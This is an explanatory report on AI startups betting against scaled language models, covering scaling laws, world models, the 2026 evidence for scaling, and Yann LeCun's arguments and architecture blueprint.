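# Startups Betting on Alternatives to Scaled Language Models

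## What scaled language models are and which part each startup replaces

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and since about 2020 their developers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computation. Five startups believe that scaling is the wrong way to build capable AI, or that it is not enough. AMI Labs is the Paris company of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, who created the image database ImageNet, co-founded World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy in September 2026, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. Liquid AI and Inception are American, and Sakana AI is Japanese. The five disagree about what the problem is, and each replaces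 a different part of the usual method while keeping much of the rest.

### The usual recipe

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with a large body of text and a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are set to random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all slightly that way, and goes on to the next stretch. Nobody has to label the text, because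 it already contains the correct next token at each position.

To write a reply, the program picks one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This is called autoregressive generation. In its basic form, a 500-token reply takes 500 runs, one after another. After training a model to predict the next token, developers also train it on example answers and on tasks with a reward for success, but the scaling law below describes only the next-token training.

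The network is usually a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). (Llion Jones, a co-author, later co-founded Sakana AI.) The leading translation systems then used recurrent layers, which work through a sentence step by step, or convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours. The transformer used neither. It beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and took much less time to train because more of the work ran in parallel.

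The remaining mechanism was attention. At every layer, each position in the text has a latent representation, a list of numbers that encodes the token there and the context added by earlier layers. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each list. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weighted sum of the values as the position's new list. Language models set the weights on later tokens to zero, which *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) calls masking. Without masking, the network could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

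*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) points out that attention connects any two positions in a single step, whereas recurrent and convolutional layers may need several. But attention needs a table of weights with one entry for each pair of positions, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs a million entries and a text of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion. Masking blanks out about half of them.

### Training compute and the scaling law

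When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much, another 4. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimate. The estimate leaves out the attention table, among other things, but the error is small at ordinary text lengths. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and its totals range from 1% below the estimate to 10% above it.

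Their paper is better known for its scaling law. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss L with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The exponents a and b are small, so returns diminish fast. Halving the second term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as many tokens.

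Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text with a similar compute budget. The first two rows below show the formula's results for the two models. The last row repeats the Chinchilla calculation with constants that other researchers corrected in 2024.

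| Model and constants | N | D | 6ND (FLOP) | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 2022 constants | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 constants | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

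A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about one in seven. Small differences in loss can go with differences that users would notice. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only slightly lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. At Chinchilla's size, their recommendation works out to about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

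The constants published in 2022 do not support that ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the 2022 fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20. The table shows the same problem with the 2022 fit. At the best split of a budget, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens should lower the loss equally, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give 0.028 and 0.046, and the corrected ones give two nearly equal numbers.

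Nobody would plan a large training run in 2026 from those five constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve many users has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. The form of the law has held up better than the constants. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that raises the share of variance explained on one large set of training runs from 99.5% to 99.8%.

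### Five parts, five companies

The recipe for scaled language models consists of the training data, what the model learns to predict, its layers, the order in which it generates output, and how developers make a new model.

Chinchilla was trained on web pages, books, news, computer code and Wikipedia. AMI Labs and World Labs want models that learn from video and other records of the physical world. The internet is full of video, but according to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), the scarcest input is recordings that pair what a machine did with what happened next, since robot logs can't be scraped from the web.

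Both companies change what the model predicts as well as the data it learns from. AMI Labs builds on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a latent representation of missing or future input rather than the input itself. VentureBeat gives the example of a car driving down a street, where a useful prediction covers the car's path and speed but ignores the light on every leaf behind it. World Labs's model Atlas, by contrast, is designed to produce visible output. It takes in images, each tied to a camera position, and generates new views of the scene along with its 3D geometry.

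Liquid AI changes the layers but keeps the data and the target. It sells hybrid models, which replace many of a transformer's attention layers with layers that need less computation, such as convolutions. A convolution combines a fixed number of neighbouring tokens, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. Distant tokens can therefore influence each other only through several convolution layers or through the remaining attention layers.

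Inception changes the order of generation. Its diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine many tokens in parallel, so the number of times the model runs depends on how many refinement rounds it uses rather than on the length of the reply.

Sakana AI's best-known departure from scaling is model merging, which combines the parameters or layers of existing models into a new one, with little or no further training. The usual method starts from random parameters and uses the full 6ND of training compute. Merging needs little compute only because others have already trained the original models.

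| Company | What it changes | Usual recipe | Its replacement | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Data and prediction target | Text; the next token | Video and other sensory data; latent representations | Neural networks that learn from unlabelled data |
| World Labs | Data and output | Text in, text out | Images, video and 3D data in; views and 3D scenes out | The transformer, autoregressive generation, scaling |
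| Liquid AI | Layers | Attention throughout | Hybrid of attention and cheaper layers | Text, next-token training, autoregressive generation |
| Inception | Generation order | One token at a time | Many tokens refined in parallel | Text, tokens, scaling |
| Sakana AI | How developers make new models | Training from random parameters | Merging existing models | The language models it merges |

These startups therefore differ in how far they depart from scaled language models. Inception and Liquid AI still sell language models. Inception describes its products as next-generation large language models in *When Every Millisecond Matters*, and in *Diffusion at Scale* it advertises that its latest model is over 40 times larger than its first. World Labs also embraces scaling but objects to text as the thing to scale. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion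 transformer", credits scaling with most of the progress in modern AI, and reports that each new level of compute brought new abilities. LeCun departs furthest, since he considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

The scaling law gives some idea of how much these changes could improve models, and of how hard it is to compare them. Hoffmann and colleagues urged designers of future models to raise the two exponents. A better kind of layer might do that, or might lower A and B, or reduce the compute needed per token. It could not lower E, which is a property of the text. So Liquid AI's approach can in principle compete with transformers on the same curve. AMI Labs' and World Labs' approaches share no curve with language models, because a loss on latent representations or video frames measures something other than a loss on text. Comparing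 them with language models requires tasks that both kinds of system can attempt, and the choice of tasks is open to dispute.

### The meanings of "world model"

AMI Labs and World Labs both say they build world models, but they mean slightly different things by the term. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li calls it one of the "most overloaded" in AI. She traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality.

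The technical meaning of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. An agent's action changes the state of the world, meaning the complete facts about every object, position and velocity. The agent never has access to the state itself, so it chooses its next action from observations, such as a camera image. A world model in this sense predicts what will follow from an action. Many current projects go back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an agent should first learn a simulated version of its environment, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*. Ha later co-founded Sakana AI.

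LeCun uses the term "world model" in a similar way. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he describes it as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, by Odyssey, another startup in the field, accordingly treats JEPA as one version of the reinforcement-learning idea.

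Li defines world models more broadly and sorts them by their output. A renderer produces observations, as pixels for people to look at. A simulator produces state, meaning geometry and physics that other software can compute with. A planner produces actions. Under LeCun's definition, a planner would use a world model rather than be one, and a video generator that takes no actions as input would not count as a world model. JEPA fits awkwardly into Li's scheme because its predictions are neither pixels nor geometry that an engineer could inspect.

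Even models with visible output differ in whether they generate motion themselves or leave it to a physics engine. Marble, World Labs' main product, generates a 3D scene together with collision meshes, the simplified surfaces that a physics engine uses to determine where objects are solid. If a cup falls in that scene, the separate engine calculates its motion. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 doesn't use a physics engine and generates each new frame directly from the user's actions.

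A world model, defined loosely enough to cover both companies, predicts how an environment will change, ideally in response to an agent's actions, with a camera movement counting as an action. A generative world model outputs its predictions as images, video or a 3D scene, while a JEPA keeps them in latent form. (Researchers also use "world model" for whatever internal picture of its subject matter a language model may have formed from text.) Success with one kind of world model does not carry over to the others. World Labs warns that renderers are built to produce plausible-looking output, and that nobody should rely on it to design a building or train a robot.

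## The case for continuing to scale language models

The startups are betting mainly against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the leading language models. The case for continuing to scale these models is that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten cleverly designed ones, that the gains from scale have been fairly predictable, and that developers can keep adding abilities to the same base model.

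People who argue about scaling often conflate claims of very different strength. The most modest is that more computation will keep producing better models. A much stronger claim is that scaling alone is enough for general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work that people can do. Someone who doubts the stronger claim can still expect the language-model companies to reach general intelligence first by any means, including new algorithms and designs taken from rivals. This last possibility should worry the startups most, since they could lose even if they are right that scaling is not enough.

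### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computation is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. Building in human knowledge helps a researcher with a fixed budget, but within a few years far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

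In one of Sutton's examples, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. Statistical learning replaced models of words and the vocal tract in speech recognition, and hand-designed detectors of edges and other features in computer vision.

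Sutton's essay is weaker evidence against the five startups than it may seem. It compares search and learning with hand-coded knowledge, and most of what the startups propose, including JEPAs and diffusion language models, is also learning. The clearest exception is World Labs' use of a physics engine for motion, since programmers wrote the engine's rules by hand. Language models are also an odd example of the essay's lesson, because their training text is itself a record of human knowledge. Sutton's argument does give a reason to distrust small experiments, because a design that outperforms others at small scale may not do so at large scale.

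### Predictable gains from one base model

The scaling law lets a developer use a series of small models to estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. A company with a new design has to establish its own scaling law. But much of the recent improvement in language models has come from later stages of training and use, which the law does not cover.

Advocates of scaling see little reason to start again because developers have added reinforcement learning, image input, tools and agents to language models while keeping the same kind of network. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. To handle images, developers cut a picture into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers like those the transformer uses for tokens. To use a tool, the model writes a command as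 text, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back into the model's input. An agent is a model that repeats this loop, sometimes for hours.

Progress sped up as developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared these models with earlier ones on four measures. On three, the change was best described as a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. Progress on the fourth did not accelerate. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each answer, because developers increased both at about the same time.

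This is good evidence that some kind of scaling works, but it suggests that nobody could have predicted the gains by extrapolating a curve. The newer kinds of scaling may also slow down. The length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation and could no longer grow so quickly from a small base.

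### Results in mathematics and physics in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching through proofs. The result is therefore evidence about language models in general.

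On September 8 OpenAI announced that it had solved a harder problem, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a singularity. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof, and that Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, confirmed it. The work took about a week and cost "millions of dollars" in computing, OpenAI executives told Axios in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from his group's work. His question concerns how much the agents found on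 their own, not whether the proof is correct.

In October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they cannot stay that way, and at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese site DoNews (2026). Local smoothing implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The latter holds that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have full dimension, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

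OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. It published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it called its manuscripts "raw research data" that mathematicians still had to turn into understanding. The announcement also included a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis, which is an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

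On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he had found "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the maintainers and users of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and that it proves exactly this statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

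The amount of human help varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a comparison between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and 377 results that OpenAI released in early October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is evidence of what a specialist can do with a language model. The 377 results are a better guide to what a model can do alone, although few of those problems are as famous.

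*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test, using 50 unpublished physics calculations collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem requires finding a paper about black holes in five dimensions, reworking its equations for four, and writing a program to solve the result numerically. Each agent attempted the problems once with web access and once without.

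| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost per problem with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. With only one run per condition, differences of a few problems mean little. The gap between the top two models and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much scale matters, because the models also differ in training and design.

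Models scored lower on another benchmark, *PHYRD*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results. The models got between 49% and 68% of the problems entirely right. On questions that changed the theoretical conditions, their scores without outside material ranged from 19% to 74%. The difference between the two benchmarks may come partly from the marking, since Chandra and colleagues checked only final answers.

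Chandra and colleagues also stress they chose "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques. In their experience, current agents lack a physicist's "taste" for which questions are interesting and adapt poorly when a problem turns out to be too hard. They acknowledge that they have not measured this and that other researchers may have found otherwise.

These results make it very hard to argue that language models have stopped improving, but they are weaker evidence about why the models improved. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that running thousands of copies of a model, a form of scaling, can be effective, but OpenAI has not provided a comparison with a smaller model or fewer agents. Proofs and numerical answers are also unusually easy to check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Success on such problems may not carry over to work without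 a clear right answer, or to the physical tasks that interest AMI Labs and World Labs.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The main public measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, at least, Anthropic's progress had not yet slowed as some expected it to with reinforcement learning.

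The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's overall judgement.

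METR's explanation is a problem for anyone who credits the speed-up to scaling. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not account for the speed-up, and they tentatively guess that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it. Growth in compute may still drive much of the underlying progress, but METR attributes the recent acceleration mostly to better research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives computation a larger role. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computers. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, and doubling both inputs doubles it. After accounting for the extra computers,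 he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If he is right, scaling matters a good deal, but part of its benefit comes from running thousands of experiments rather than from one enormous training run.

### Doubts that scaling alone is enough

None of this evidence shows that scaling alone would produce general intelligence, and the leading companies are not testing whether it would, because they also change their algorithms constantly. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, with larger training runs and spending on data accounting for the rest.

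Many researchers doubted in 2025 that scaling would be enough. In March of that year the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence. The survey predates all the results above, and some respondents might answer differently now. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous, since it could mean only next-token training or also include reinforcement learning and agents.

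Sutton himself does not treat computation as sufficient. In early 2026 he helped launch the Foundation for Science and AI Research with the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Barry Barish. According to Anthropic's (2026) summary, its founding essay argues that more capable AI will require better scientific understanding as well as more compute.

Such doubts help the startups less than one might expect, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to stick to current approaches. A respondent to the AAAI survey could have answered "very unlikely" and still have expected one of them to reach general intelligence first. Both companies can fund research unrelated to scale, and can adopt a rival's design if it works. They also have more money for this than the startups do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI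 companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and points out that revenue buys more compute. The 2026 results make these companies the favourites in mathematics and well-defined calculation. The case is more speculative for general intelligence, since it assumes that they can invent or copy in time whatever is still missing.

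## AMI Labs and Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun thinks language models understand too little of the physical world to cope with situations outside their training, and that more text will not fix this. He accepts that they can write code and do mathematics. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris in December 2025 to build an alternative.

### From Meta to Paris

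LeCun developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and later shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and co-founded its AI research lab. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and recruited its chief executive to help lead a team pursuing "superintelligence". That autumn Meta began cutting about 600 AI jobs (AP, 2025). LeCun announced in November that he would leave. Meta planned to work with his startup but did not invest in it. At a conference that December, he said Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative models, so research like his startup's had to happen elsewhere (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*).

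LeCun is executive chairman. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded Nabla, whose software writes up doctors' notes. Saining Xie is chief science officer, Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer, and Michael Rabbat runs the work on world models. AMI Labs also lists Laurent Solly and Min Lin among its founders.

In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion. It had twelve employees at the time, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*, which called the deal Europe's largest seed round to date. The $3.5 billion valuation excludes the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Adding that money brings the valuation to about $4.5 billion, which would give the new investors a little under a quarter of the company. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) names five lead investors, among them Jeff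 Bezos's investment office, and many others, including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures.

Nabla, AMI's first partner, gets first access to AMI's world models and hopes to use them in autonomous medical software that the US regulator, the FDA, could certify. But the deal is weak evidence of outside demand. Nabla (2025) describes LeCun as a founding investor, LeBrun remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, and two of AMI's five lead investors had already invested in Nabla. LeBrun said in the announcement that world models would "complement today's LLMs", which is much milder than LeCun's advice to researchers to stop working on language models.

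### The timeline and the promise of openness

LeCun told Wired that AMI would release its first models "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). LeBrun told Wired that commercial applications could take years. Both could be right, since a research model needs much more work before it becomes a product.

LeCun's forecast for the whole field is bolder. Tech Brew (2025) quotes him as saying that world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and that "nobody in their right mind" would then use language models of today's type. That puts the deadline between 2028 and 2030. The qualifier "of today's type" leaves some room for argument about whether the forecast came true, because language models change so fast that the 2025 versions will be obsolete by then even if he is wrong.

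On its website, AMI promises to work with outside researchers through "open publications and open source". At its launch, it made a slightly narrower commitment to publish papers and open-source some of its technology. Papers have followed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) presents a group of late-May preprints from LeCun's circle as support for the JEPA approach and as evidence that current models are still brittle. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study arguing that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*).

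The company has disclosed much less about its own systems. Its website and launch announcement cover its aims, people and investors, but not model sizes, training data, compute or test results. In June 2026 its updates page still had a single entry, the March launch. By early December AMI appeared to have released no model or product under its own name. Nine months is too short to call the promise broken. For now, outsiders cannot see what the billion dollars is funding, so they have to judge LeCun's approach by published research, much of it from his years at Meta.

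### What LeCun concedes

LeCun explained his position at length in a September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces the keynote in Chinese. In it, he said that AI can write code, do mathematics, pass the bar exam and win the Mathematical Olympiad. Dina reported that he said in July that language models handle sequences of symbols well.

LeCun expects symbols to be the easy case because a vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every possible next token a probability. It cannot do that for every possible next video frame, and much of what a frame will show is unpredictable anyway. If a camera points at the corner of a room, for example, nothing in the current frame shows whether somebody is about to walk in. AMI therefore prefers to predict latent representations.

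LeCun also measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn, which gives little credit for exam results. He regards a system that needed training for a task in advance as merely following a recipe. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load a dishwasher almost without instruction. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that drives itself everywhere.

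That description fits the bar exam better than it fits the results of 2026, such as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was in no training set. LeCun could reply that the model recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians often do that too. The driving comparison is also uneven, because the teenager has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving. LeCun would agree, since he thinks those years gave the teenager a world model. But then the fair comparison is with a language model that has finished its main training, which can often learn a new text task from a few examples in its prompt.

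### The data argument

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model's training text with what a small child sees. He puts the public text on the internet at about 20 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens. At up to three bytes per token, that is

30 × 10^12 tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10^14 bytes.

A person would need about 400,000 years to read it. For the child, he counts about a million nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain, each carrying roughly one byte per second, which makes 2 megabytes per second for both eyes. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, so the total is

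16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

(The Chinese text of the keynote has 60,000 waking hours, which must be a mistake, since four years contain only about 35,000.) LeCun concludes that text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

By LeCun's own count, a child takes in about as many bytes through the senses in four years as language models get from the text humanity has published online. The comparison shows how plentiful sensory data is, but it does not show that language models are short of data.

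Raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because a byte that could have been predicted from earlier ones adds nothing new. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, and at that rate the 30 trillion tokens come to about 10^13 bytes, roughly a ninth of the raw figure. The visual data from a child looking at a quiet room should compress much further, because each moment looks almost exactly like the one before. LeCun has answered that redundancy is useful, since a model that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related and would learn nothing from pure noise. This is a fair point, but it means that the number of bytes cannot settle the matter for either side. The answer depends on which facts about the world a learner can extract from each source.

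Children born blind also complicate the argument. They learn to talk and reason without the 10^14 bytes from the eyes, although they have touch and movement, which a model trained only on text lacks. Many of today's language models also train on images. The data argument is therefore stronger against relying on text alone than against scaled transformers.

### The argument from accumulating errors

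In talks since 2023 LeCun has also argued that autoregressive generation is bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, and that these errors are independent. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, this probability is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000, after 1,000. A 50% chance at 1,000 tokens would require e to be about 0.0007.

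The formula is correct, but the argument depends mostly on the assumption that no error can be undone. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. If a model corrected 99 of every 100 errors, its effective error rate would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and its chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an uncorrected error would rise to 90%. Self-correction at that rate only postpones the problem, since the chance falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens.

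An outside check helps more. Suppose a program tests the work after every 100 tokens and the model redoes any stretch that fails. Each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, so a stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, and a 1,000-token task takes about 2,700 tokens. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the chance of eventual success no longer drops sharply as the task gets longer. Lean provides this kind of check in mathematics, and test suites do something similar for code.

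LeCun's concession about code and mathematics therefore weakens his argument about compounding errors. A single wrong step can ruin a proof, so if errors compounded as the formula implies, long proofs should have been among the last things language models managed. The argument is stronger where checking is slow or impossible, as in much ordinary work and in any physical task where a mistake breaks something. World models also accumulate errors when they predict far ahead by feeding their own predictions back in, and they have to correct those errors by observing the world again.

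### Predicting the consequences of actions

LeCun's other main argument is that an agent needs a world model to act in unfamiliar situations. It has no practised response to copy, so it has to predict what each possible action would lead to and compare the results. LeCun sees no reason why learning to predict other people's text should give a system a model of the physical world.

LeCun also objected in the keynote to how language models compute. He said that a network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers and emits a token is only reacting, with no reasoning in that step. Reasoning models make up for this by writing out intermediate steps, but LeCun would rather the system search directly among possible actions.

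Most defenders of language models can accept that good action requires prediction, but they disagree with LeCun about where a predictive model can come from. Text is full of actions and their results, such as a command and the computer's response, a chess move and the reply, or a repair manual's warning about what happens if a bolt is too tight. A network that has to predict the results may do best by learning something about the process that links them to the actions. It would then have a predictive model that nobody set out to build. This is possible in principle, and it is more plausible for software, where text records nearly everything that happens, than for the force needed to pick up an egg. Experiments are needed to show how far it holds for physical objects.

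### The 2022 blueprint

LeCun described the system he wants in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper he posted in 2022, while he was still at Meta. It has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that would follow from possible actions.
- The cost module rates each state with a single number, lower being better. One part of it is fixed by the designers and expresses basic drives and limits, and another, the critic, learns to estimate future costs.
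- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs, which the critic uses for training.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

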